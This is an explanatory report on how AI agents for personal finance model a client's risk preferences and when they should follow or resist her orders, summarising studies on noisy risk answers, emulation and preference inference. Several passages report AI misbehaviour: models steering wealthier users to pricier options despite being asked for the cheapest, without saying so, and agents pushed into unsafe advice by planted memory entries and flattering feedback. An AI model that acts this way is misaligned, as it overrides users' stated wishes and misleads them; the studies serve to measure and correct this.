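Concrete stated preferences seem to be more useful than abstract ones. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who had reported how much seven qualities of an AI system's answers mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. Their stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features they rewarded. Written feedback was more informative. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had requested brevity, including those who had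 done so only in a previous conversation. Rating chatbot answers is very different from investing, but the result suggests that "keep two years of bills in cash" will help an agent more than "security matters to me".

### Unequal skill at instructing an agent

If an agent relies on written instructions, its results may depend on how well the client writes them. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so each pair of agents was dividing a possible gain of $4,000. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, saw examples of good and bad ones, and could run practice negotiations as often as they liked.

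Everyone in the experiment had the same goal, to capture as much of the $4,000 as possible, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. Yet the text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation in outcomes. The measured personal characteristics of the people who wrote them accounted for about 17%, although the agents never saw this information. Outcomes were at least as unequal as when people negotiated for themselves, and switching to a better model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency", and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

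In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a small market among its own staff, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should bargain. The agents then traded without consulting anyone. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining were no more likely to sell, and they didn't sell for significantly more once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices. Buyers who had asked for it didn't pay significantly less.

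The choice of model mattered more. Sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more per item than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People represented by Haiku rated their deals as fair as people represented by Opus did.

The interviews may explain part of the contrast. An interviewer asks everyone for the same basic information, so less depends on how well a person can write a playbook. But the two markets differed in many other ways, and Anthropic describes its own market as a pilot with a self-selected group. For a firm that serves the public, an interview still seems the safer default, because a blank text box favours clients who already know how to brief an AI agent.

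Short interviews miss things too. One employee's agent judged his taste well but bought him the same snowboard he already owned, because it didn't know he had one. A financial agent could make the same mistake by buying our client a fund that holds the same shares as one in an account the agent can't see.

### The same client asked twice

Most automated advice still begins with a question about risk, and people don't answer it consistently. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) began with a US government survey of the same households in 2007 and 2009. Both times, respondents chose one of four answers, from none to substantial, to describe how much financial risk they were willing to take. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person replied, 41% gave a different answer the second time, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47.

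Some of these people had surely changed their minds, because the financial crisis of 2008 fell between the interviews. But the average answer barely changed, and the results were similar in a calmer period. A Swiss and German study asked 171 people to rate their willingness on a scale from 0 to 10, and 36% changed their rating by at least two points within six months.

Bakshi and colleagues then tested how such changes affect AI advice. They gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two descriptions of each of 800 of the American households. Both descriptions gave the same age, education, income and wealth, and they differed only in whether they included the risk answer from 2007 or 2009. Each model recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in shares.

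Across all households, including those whose answer had stayed the same, the recommendation moved by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Where the answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Random variation in the models explains little of this, because sending an identical description twice moved the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. If nothing but our client's answer changed, a shift of 30 points would move $120,000 of her $400,000 into or out of shares.

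Telling the models that they were fiduciaries who must act in the client's best interest did not help. Bakshi and colleagues tested different wordings on a subset of 100 households, and with this instruction the average movement was still between 13 and 19 points. The models let one answer dominate. Ross and Lo (2026) also found this pattern in *One Size Fits None* and criticised it because it leaves risk capacity largely out of the advice.

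Younger clients got the least stable advice. It moved by an average of 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models reacted more strongly when they did, partly because the models limit how much an older client should hold in shares whatever she says. The advice also moved more for poorer households than for richer ones, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for age, income and education. Our client is in the age group that got the most stable advice, but even there a changed answer moved the advice by 29 points on average.

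Bakshi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost money, and they don't claim to know the right allocation for any household. They also don't claim that human advisers would do better, since anyone who ties a portfolio closely to one noisy answer will have the same problem.

### How much weight an answer deserves

Some movement in the advice is reasonable, because the answer does contain information. Statistical theory gives a way to estimate how much. Let x be the client's answer, t her true attitude to risk and e the noise, which covers such things as her mood that day or a misread question:

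x = t + e

The reliability of an answer, ρ, is the share of the variation in people's answers (x) that comes from their true attitudes (t), so ρ = var(t)/var(x). If the noise is independent each time, the correlation between people's first and second answers estimates ρ. In the American survey, that correlation is 0.47.

The adviser also knows some facts about her, such as her age, income and wealth. Let m be the answer those facts would predict, and R² the share of the variation in answers that they explain, so R² = var(m)/var(x). In the survey, R² is 0.21. A sensible adviser starts at m and moves part of the way towards what the client said:

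estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m)

The best value of λ is the covariance of t − m with x − m, divided by the variance of x − m. The difference x − m equals (t − m) + e, and the noise is unrelated to both her attitude and the facts, so the covariance is simply the variance of t − m. That equals var(t) − var(m), and the variance of x − m equals var(x) − var(m). Dividing both by var(x) gives:

λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

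The formula includes R² because the facts already explain some of the reliable part of the answer. The rest is noisier than the whole answer, so it should get less weight than ρ alone would imply.

Suppose the scale runs from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). Our client answers 4, but the facts about her predict 2 (average risk). The adviser should read her answer as the predicted 2 plus 0.33 of the 2-point gap, or about 2.7.

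Most of the models in the audit barely discounted the answer to the risk question. Bakshi and colleagues compared the models' responses to the ordinary prompt with their responses when told that such answers were very reliable. With the ordinary prompt, five models reacted to the answer at least 96% as strongly as when told it was very reliable, and the two Claude models reacted 89% and 77% as strongly. With proper discounting, the figure would have been about 33%. By that standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

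That comparison assumes that a model's output when told the answer is reliable reflects the model's own standard for how attitude should affect a portfolio. Bakshi and colleagues can't verify this, because the message might change the output too much or not at all. The result also depends on ρ, which the survey understates if some people's attitudes changed between 2007 and 2009. The table shows how the discount changes at higher values of ρ, with R² held at 0.21.

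| Reliability ρ | Discount λ | An answer of 4 when the facts predict 2 | Movement in the models' advice, relative to the discounted standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (the survey) | 0.33 | 2.7 | 2.4 to 3.3 times |
| 0.57 (the six-month study) | 0.46 | 2.9 | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 3.2 | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

Bakshi and colleagues know of no single risk question with a reliability as high as 0.80, so the models probably overreact, but nobody can say exactly how much.

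Under this formula, the more the agent knows about the client, the less her own answer counts. If the facts explained 35% of the variation in answers instead of 21%, λ would fall to 0.18 and the agent would read her 4 as about 2.4. An agent that added her bank records and trading history to the facts could almost ignore what she said. The discount is right on average across many people with similar facts, but our client may be one of those who meant exactly what they said. Bakshi and colleagues point out that risk tolerance, unlike risk capacity, is for the client to state.

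### Warning the model or asking the client

The simplest remedy that Bakshi and colleagues tested was to add one line telling the model that about four in ten people change their answer within a couple of years. This reduced the average movement in advice by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models. But the models then relied largely on the client's age instead of her answer, and they pulled everyone towards a middling portfolio. For clients who had refused to take any risk, the average recommended allocation to shares rose from 4% to 22%.

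For a cautious client with $400,000, that would mean $88,000 in shares instead of $16,000. The change might be a useful correction if she had ticked the wrong box, but if she meant her answer, the agent would have overridden her because of a statistic about other people, and she would have no way of knowing.

Bakshi and colleagues found that adding people's answers to three questions about how likely they were to invest in particular products did not help most models tell real differences between clients from noise. This was because the advice varied less from one occasion to the next, but also differed less between clients. The advice became more cautious too, by 6 to 12 points.

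Those questions asked about specific products, so the result doesn't rule out that a better questionnaire would help. In theory, averaging three equally good versions of the original risk question would raise its reliability from 0.47 to 0.73. By the same reasoning, λ would then rise to about 0.60, and our client's 4 would count as 3.2. Nobody has yet tested whether this would steady the models' advice.

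Asking the client about the change produced the best results. Bakshi and colleagues gave the models 200 households, each with an earlier risk answer and a new one a step away on the scale. The adviser asked which statement fitted the client now and, if it differed from her earlier answer, whether she had changed her mind, misunderstood the question or was unsure. In one version, the scripted client replied that she had misunderstood and that her earlier answer still held, so good advice should stay the same. In another, she said that she had deliberately changed her mind, so the advice should change.

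| What the model received | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer alone | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The new answer and a warning about noise | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| The new answer and the client's explanation | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning gave the model no way to tell a slip from a change of mind, so it roughly halved both movements. The client's explanation supplied that information. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the benefit came from what the client said. The test of 28,000 requests cost about $60, so the main drawback of asking is that it takes the client's time.

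Real conversations will go less smoothly. The scripted replies were clear, and although clients could say they were unsure, none did. Many real clients would, and some would say whatever sounded sensible. Bakshi and colleagues also supplied the question, so the test doesn't show whether a model would ask it unprompted. Every household had at least $5,000 in financial assets, which leaves out the poorest.

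*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which volunteers played one of three investors, described in a short text, while an AI adviser questioned them in a live conversation. The adviser identified 70% of the investors' preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. For an investor who liked both risk and undervalued companies, the adviser identified only 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

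Some of the errors came from the volunteers, who confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares. Others came from the model, which sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had expressed, especially when a person was unsure or contradicted themselves. A wrong profile could be worse than none. When the adviser had captured no more than half of the preferences, people's rankings of shares tended to correlate slightly negatively with the expert's, while with no profile the correlation was positive but very weak.

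Takayanagi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and current models should make fewer of these errors. Their human expert also held only nine conversations. But a better model doesn't remove a client's confusion about what she is being asked. The study's participants were only playing a part, though, and may have been more confused than real investors would be.

Our client's contradiction also differs from the one Bakshi and colleagues tested. Her earlier and later answers agree, but her behaviour conflicts with them. The agent could usefully ask her why she sold. If she needed cash, her answer on the form may be accurate, and she should keep a larger reserve. If she thought prices would keep falling, the agent can show her what happened after each sale. If she couldn't bear to watch the losses, her answer is probably wrong and she may need fewer shares.

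The agent could then write a short account of what it has understood and ask the client to correct it. Ellis and Huang found that descriptions Claude wrote from people's choices were more accurate than people's own, which gives some reason to expect this to work, though participants in that experiment could not edit the descriptions. The agent should also date the account and ask the client again when the market next falls, because a client who explains in a calm month why she sold is describing a state of mind she is no longer in.

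## Building an agent that decides as the client would

An agent that asks its client about everything saves her little work, and she won't always be available to answer. It can instead use emulation, which means making the choice that a model of the client predicts she would make. Developers have four main ways to build such a model and often combine them.

### Four ways to model a client

The simplest way to build such an agent is to give it a written profile of the client to read before each decision. *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes profiles made for 80 volunteers who traded with virtual money. Software first calculated facts from each person's records, such as how concentrated the portfolio was. Several AI agents then each studied one subject, such as risk or reactions to losses, and the system checked their conclusions for conflicts and combined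 them. Anything the records didn't support stayed "unknown". One volunteer's profile shows that they held losing positions 1.21 times as long as winning ones, and lists panic selling as unknown.

The builder can also skip the summary and put the client's past choices straight into the prompt, as Ellis and Huang did with the more accurate of their two agents. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, compared the two methods on 500 people from a long-running German household survey. Three models predicted each person's answers to 183 questions from up to 766 other answers, given either as a written portrait or as a plain record. With all the answers, every model was more accurate using the plain record, by 0.3 to 9.8 percentage points. With fewer answers, the portrait sometimes did better. A client can also read and correct a portrait, which few people would do with 766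 answers.

A third method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. One client makes too few choices for this, so researchers usually train a model on many people's choices and then use it to predict one person's. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Fine-tuning improved the model's predictions about people outside the training data, and the gains carried over to new tasks. Later work in the same line of research found that the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant makes it behave less like people. In those tests, telling an ordinary chat assistant to play a particular person did not improve its predictions about individuals.

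The fourth method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and finds actions that score well. The inverse version starts with the actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A common version assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always:

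P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b))

Here V(a) is what option a is worth to the client, the sum runs over all her options, and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. The method adjusts V until the choices she made become likely.

*Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) applies a similar idea to investments. It assumes that an investor weighs expected return against variance and picks the best available portfolio. In the simplest case, let w be the fraction of her savings in shares, m the yearly return she expects above cash, v the variance of that return and A her aversion to risk. She maximises wm − Aw²v/2, which gives w = m/(Av), so an observer can calculate:

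A = m/(wv)

If shares beat cash by 4% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, our client's half-and-half split implies a risk aversion, A, of about 3.1. If she then sells most of her shares and keeps 10% of her savings in them, the formula gives 15.6, as if she had become five times as averse to risk in a week. The paper reports tests of its method on automated portfolios and seven mutual funds, whose managers presumably panic less than private savers.

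Once the agent has a numerical estimate of the client's attitude to risk, it can choose investments she has never considered. *Robo-Advising* (2021) describes such a system, which infers an investor's risk profile and then plans a portfolio over many periods. Copying her past choices gives less guidance in a new situation, so builders have good reason to want the agent to learn her goals as well.

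### Predicting survey answers

The best-known models of real individuals come from the study that became *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers then put each transcript into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person. The agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a standard US questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which recounts that result, the figure was about 70% for agents given only demographic facts.

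The revised paper uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and separates survey answers from choices with real money at stake. These choices came from five economic games, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to give away. The error in the last column is the average distance between the predicted and actual choices, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Survey answers correct | Error in the money games |
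|---|---|---|
| The same guess for everyone (most common answer or average choice) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts in the prompt | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview and survey answers in the prompt | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The richer prompts closed much of the gap on survey answers. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, but this overstates how well the agents capture individual differences, because the same calculation gives 75% for a method that ignores the individual altogether. Most of the gain also seems possible without long interviews. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy with the interview alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

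Other studies disagree about how much personal detail helps. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models with rich personal data reached an average accuracy of 74.8%, not significantly better than with demographic facts alone. Kinzinger and Hartmann found larger gains, with one model scoring about 65% with no information about the person and 76.2% with the full record. Their best combination of model and method reached 78.8%. All these scores give partial credit for near misses, so they aren't comparable with Park and colleagues' percentages. The two studies probably differ partly because Kinzinger and Hartmann took their German test questions from the same broad survey as the background answers, while *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tested predictions on questions less closely related to its data.

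A model can also score well on accuracy when it has learned little about anyone. On a five-point scale, guessing 3 or 4 for everybody comes within a point of anyone who answers 4. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes this point about personality scores, where many models stayed close to the population average. Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore also measured whether the models ranked people correctly on each question. The best correlation was 0.59, where 1 means that predictions and real answers rose and fell together exactly. This measure matters to builders because an agent that treats every client as average fails the unusual ones, who have the most to gain from a personal model.

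### Predicting what people do with money

Financial choices have proved harder to predict. In Park and colleagues' money games, none of the agents that relied on prompts alone predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone. Adding interviews and surveys did not significantly change the error. The agents too often chose as if they wanted only to maximise earnings, and fine-tuning did not fix this. The fine-tuned models had smaller errors but gave nearly everyone the same answer. These games mostly test generosity and trust, so they are only indirect evidence about selling shares.

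He and colleagues tested whether models could predict a person's trades. Over three months, volunteers could buy and sell shares at live market prices. After each market close, seven models received a person's profile, holdings, recent trades and recent app activity, along with market news. The models then predicted whether that person would trade the next day and, if so, which shares they would buy or sell.

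People traded on only about a quarter of the days, so always predicting "no trade" was right 75.2% of the time. A rule that anyone who traded today would trade tomorrow was right 79.8% of the time, and none of the models reliably beat it. The most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 79.2% of the time but correctly predicted only 35% of the days on which people traded. Gemini 3 Flash correctly predicted 77% of those days but also predicted many trades that didn't happen.

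The models were worst at predicting sales. Participants sold without buying anything on 71 days, and each model identified between three and six of those days. Small mistakes about timing and direction can also add up. One participant gained 11.0% while a simulated portfolio that followed the model's predictions lost 8.4%, though He and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a typical result.

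When the researchers withheld each person's recent trades from GPT-5.6 Sol, its accuracy in predicting whether people would trade fell by 23.5 points. Withholding the long-term profile lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, though in 60% of cases it changed the list of shares the model named. Participants also rated the model's explanations out of five, giving an average of 3.4 for how well they fitted their general strategy and 2.4 for how well they fitted their reason for the particular decision.

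The volunteers had no money at stake, and three months is a short time. Still, our client would be harder to predict than most of them. She trades perhaps once in several years, so the agent would have no recent trades to go on, and the decision that matters is a sale. Past choices predicted later ones better in Ellis and Huang's experiment, but the lotteries there were nearly the same as earlier ones.

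Where the profile gives no guidance, the agent falls back on the underlying model's habits, which have changed. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller, certain sum. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6 tokens, which is cautious. GPT-5.6 was indifferent at about 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral. They found that newer models increasingly treat such choices as arithmetic. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was even more so and often refused to choose. The same short profile of a nervous client could therefore produce different trades on different models.

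*Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) compared seven older models' answers to 14 questions about risk, loss and patience with those of people in 53 countries. The models' answers were closer to one another's than to those of people in almost any country. Fine-tuning may help. The paper cites Japanese research in which fine-tuning a model on people's choices brought its decisions closer to human ones, particularly about losses. But a model trained on the choices of people in general would still have to learn how its particular client reacts to losses.

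### Why behaviour alone cannot separate fear from error

The agent could predict our client's sales perfectly without identifying why she sells. Suppose her share fund has fallen from $200,000 to $140,000, and over the next year it will either regain $40,000 or lose another $20,000. The true chance of a recovery is 60%. An investor who knew this and gave equal weight to a dollar lost and a dollar gained would hold, because the expected gain is $16,000.

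The table describes two versions of our client who would both sell. The first knows the odds but weighs each dollar lost as heavily as four dollars gained. The second weighs gains and losses equally but wrongly believes that shares seldom recover.

| | Fearful of loss | Mistaken about recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery she believes in | 60% | 20% |
| Weight of a dollar lost | 4 | 1 |
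| Value of holding, in dollars | 0.6 × 40,000 − 0.4 × 4 × 20,000 = −8,000 | 0.2 × 40,000 − 0.8 × 20,000 = −8,000 |
| Predicted action | Sell | Sell |
| Action if she came to believe the true odds | Sell | Hold |

Holding has the same value in both columns, so the strength of her wish to sell doesn't distinguish them either. If she believes the chance of recovery is p and gives each dollar lost a weight of k, she sells whenever k is greater than 2p/(1 − p). The agent can infer from her sale only that her p and k satisfy this inequality.

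This difference determines whether showing her the true odds would help. A program that merely copies her doesn't need to account for the difference, because it sells either way.

More evidence would help distinguish these two versions. The agent could offer her a bet on a fair coin that wins $400 or loses $200. The fearful client would refuse it and the mistaken one would accept. But a client who weighs losses normally might also refuse because she suspects that the coin isn't fair. Each new observation rules out some explanations, but a sufficiently elaborate theory of her mistakes can always fit it.

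Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions, errors included. An observer sees only her policy π, meaning what she does in each situation:

p(R) = π

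For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π, because a planner could ignore R and always output π. This holds even if the observer knows all of π from the start, so watching the client in more situations doesn't help identify her reward function.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations are among the shortest. For example, the client might want nothing and act by rote, want exactly what she does and never err, or want the opposite and err every time. For any sensible explanation, another that is about equally simple gives her the opposite goals and has her act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible explanation is more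 complicated than the absurd ones, because human biases are complex and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

Misjudging a client's goals could be expensive for her. Regret is the gap between what she gets and the best she could have had. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if an agent assumes nothing about how her goals produce her behaviour, then whatever strategy it follows, some possible set of goals would leave her with at least half the greatest possible regret.

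Inference may still be possible in practice, since people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that an agent could infer the rest from a few such assumptions and enough data. Common methods of inverse reinforcement learning already make one such assumption, that errors are random. If our client makes the same mistake every time the market falls, such a method will treat it as a preference.

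Asking her why she sold is probably the best remedy, but it also assumes that she is sincere and understands her own motives, which is reasonable for most clients most of the time. The builder should at least write the assumption down, because coding her dread of losses as an error means making a judgment about her values. Whether the agent should make a sale that it predicts she would make but considers a mistake is a separate decision.

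### When a guess about wealth outweighs the client's order

An agent's picture of its client can also affect how it carries out a task when she has said exactly what she wants. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports 325,000 trials in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes to 32 invented people, half of them wealthy and half struggling financially. The wording of the requests and the 200 options in each category were the same for everyone. In most conditions, the models could look up personal facts or read ten emails before recommending five options.

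Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier people in every category with reliable results. The table shows how much higher the average recommended price was for wealthy users than for struggling users in five of the models, first with the whole profile available and then with its financial part blocked. A negative number means the model recommended more expensive options to struggling users.

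| Model | Flights | Flights, financial data blocked | Insurance, per month | Insurance, financial data blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $284 | −$9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $217 | −$3 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $191 | −$1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $122 | −$14 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $56 | −$7 |

Personal information raised the recommendations for wealthy people more than it lowered them for struggling people. Compared with recommendations made without it, those for flights rose by an average of $85 for wealthy people and fell by $51 for struggling people. Those for insurance rose by $172 a month for wealthy people and fell by $14 a month for struggling people.

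Priyanshu and colleagues caution that a price gap alone does not show harm. Wealthier travellers may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and someone short of money may be glad to see cheap flights first. The study measured prices, not whether anyone was better off, and no real customers took part.

That defence is much weaker when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, departed furthest from that instruction. It recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to struggling ones, a gap of $208. The cheapest flight cost $91. Each answer listed five flights, so even an agent that followed the instruction perfectly would have averaged more than $91, but it would have given both groups the same list. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed the instruction far better, with gaps of $21 and $20. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed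 price against anything else.

Precise instructions worked better than adjectives. When users set a limit, such as "under $200", the gap was close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models interpret "cheapest" as cheapest for someone like this user. Instead of asking for a cheap fund, our client would therefore do better to ask for one that tracks a named index and charges less than 0.1% a year. The firm could also enforce the limit with ordinary software, which would reject any fund that charges more, whatever the model inferred about her.

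Blocking financial data nearly eliminated the gap, but blocking any other kind of data did not. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see people's employment, its insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month. The models could also work out wealth from ordinary correspondence. When they had access to the full inbox instead of the profile, the flight gap averaged about a third of its former size. When they could open only two emails, the gap was sometimes larger than with the whole inbox, apparently because they opened the financial ones first.

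A financial agent needs to know its client's balance to do its job, but it can divide the work. One part could decide how much she can afford to spend or invest, then pass a budget and a specification to another part that searches for the product and never sees her accounts. GPT-5-nano looked up financial information in 87% of trials but hardly changed its flight recommendations, which is some evidence that an agent can know about a client's wealth without acting on it. Training might therefore teach larger models to do the same.

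### Profiles that go out of date

A model of a client describes her at a particular time. *Constructive Alignment* warns that fitting a system to a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent her longer-term commitments. A profile from our client's working years might record that she readily takes risks, but that could be true only because her salary would cover any losses. When the salary stops at 67, that record becomes misleading.

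Learning continuously solves part of this problem but creates another. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024) explains that a robo-adviser that learns from feedback must choose between acting on its current beliefs about an investor and trying other portfolios to check whether those beliefs are still right. Because preferences vary over time, it can never finish checking. Trying a portfolio on a client to see how she reacts also costs real money, whereas asking her a hypothetical question takes a minute.

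The agent's memory can also become misleading even if the client hasn't changed. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on seven subjects, including finance. It gave them stored notes that mixed sound information with misleading entries, such as a past success recorded without the circumstances that explained it. The agents answered three related questions in turn, and each answer was added to their memory. In one version, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful advice.

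With that feedback, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers in 77% of cases in the first round and 83% in the third. Safety instructions in the prompt reduced the third-round figure to 54%, and adding a tool for correcting the memory reduced it to 27%. The researchers planted the bad entries, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary memories go wrong. But similar feedback could plausibly occur in finance. If the agent sells and the market drops the next day, a relieved client will probably thank it, although one day's fall is poor evidence that the sale was wise.

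A trading agent can corrupt its own evidence too. Suppose it predicts that our client would sell, sells for her, and stores the trade in her history. Next time it finds three sales instead of two and becomes more confident that she would sell, though it has learned nothing new about her. This could matter a great deal, since in He and colleagues' model, recent trades had by far the largest effect on predictions of whether someone would trade. The agent should therefore record the client's decisions separately from its own, and treat a trade she approved as weaker evidence than one she proposed.

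### Why clients may trust their copies too much

One possible safeguard is to let the client check her profile. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK, whose agents were to represent their views on household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. In an hour-long interview, they corrected the description and compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own. If the answers differed much, the system revised the description and tried again. Later, the person and the agent separately answered a new set of scenarios.

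Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but the separate answers matched less closely than this suggests. Some people and their agents always agreed on direction, while others almost never did. The agents gave strong opinions more often than the people and never chose "neither", though several people did. The agents' answers were also much more alike than the people's. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and its owner clearly disagreed, the agent was in favour and the owner was against.

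Nobody could have seen this pattern from their own agent alone. The agents matched people best on questions where most people agreed, which is where a personal description matters least. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. The interviews usually ended on a success because the system had just repaired any failure. People tend to see themselves in general descriptions, as readers of horoscopes do, and they grow attached to things they helped make. Some participants also preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, which accounted for part of the agreement.

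The study is small, and Fell presents it as exploratory. It had no comparison group of people who received an agent without helping to design it, so it can't show that taking part caused the excess trust. Most participants had no settled views on the topics, and their own answers might have differed on another day. Ellis and Huang's result is consistent with Fell's, though, since people in their study couldn't tell which of two agents predicted them better.

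Our client's approval of her profile is therefore good evidence that it contains no glaring factual errors, but weak evidence that it predicts what she will do. A better check is to hide some of her past decisions from the agent, ask it to predict them, and compare its score with a simple rule's. The firm should score predictions of her sales separately, because an agent can be right on most days by predicting that she will do nothing.

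Even this check fails for the decision that matters most, whether to sell after a market fall. She has lived through two falls with this money and sold after both, so a one-line program that always sells after a fall would predict both decisions correctly. No test on her history can show that a more elaborate model predicts this decision better, and the firm should tell her so before she lets the agent trade without her approval.

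## Responding when the client's choice would do harm

An agent that accurately copied our client would sell her shares after a market fall, whereas a fiduciary would usually advise her to keep them. The agent must decide whether to act on its prediction of what she would do when she is away, and how far to resist if she gives the order herself.

### What a panic sale costs

Suppose shares fall by 20%, cutting her fund from $200,000 to $160,000, and an agent that emulates her sells all of it. If shares then rise by 25%, selling will have cost her $40,000, because the fund would have returned to $200,000.

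That figure relies on hindsight, since nobody knew that shares would recover. A fairer test uses only what the agent could have known at the time. Assume that over the next year shares have a 60% chance of rising 25% and a 40% chance of falling another 10%. The expected gain from holding is then:

0.6 × $40,000 − 0.4 × $16,000 = $17,600

By this test the sale was a $17,600 mistake, even if shares then fell again and selling saved her $16,000. The odds are invented and generous to shares, because they imply an average return of 11% in a year. If cash paid 4%, she would earn $6,400 in interest after selling, which would reduce the expected cost to $11,200. Without interest, selling has the better expected result only if the chance of a recovery is below about 29%.

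Much of the harm to real investors seems to come after the sale. Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2022) studied 653,455 brokerage accounts in *When Do Investors Freak Out?*. They defined a panic sale as a 90% fall in the shares in a household's account within a month, with trades causing at least half of the decline. Selling protected these investors while a crisis lasted, but they often waited too long to buy back. ThinkAdvisor's *Don't Panic Over Panic Selling* (2021) reports that 58% of the study's panic sellers returned to risky assets within half a year and about 31% never did. An agent that sells for our client can therefore still help her by agreeing with her on when she will buy back.

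A client who is confident in a calm market may still sell in a crash. *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (2020) reports surveys of clients at Vanguard, a large asset manager, before, during and after the crash of early 2020. The clients who were most optimistic in February lowered their expectations the most and sold the most shares. Optimism isn't the same as willingness to take risk, but if our client wants risk because she expects prices to rise, she may stop wanting it when they fall.

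Selling could still be right for her. Suppose her other $200,000 is in cash and she has agreed to buy a retirement flat next year for $350,000. If she sells, she has $360,000 and can pay. If she holds, she has a 40% chance of ending up with $344,000 and losing the flat. Selling could also be right if she lost her job or became seriously ill, because she might then need money next year that she had set aside for her seventies.

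The advice to hold is also worthless if she can't follow it. She might hold today, watch shares drop another 10%, and sell then for a loss of $16,000. Let q be the chance that this happens, and assume it has no bearing on where shares finally end up. Holding is then worth:

(1 − q) × $17,600 − q × $16,000

This is negative once q exceeds about 52%. A client who sold after each of the last two market falls may well have a q above that. Her best course is probably to sell enough that she can bear to keep the rest.

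### Orders, predictions and standing rules

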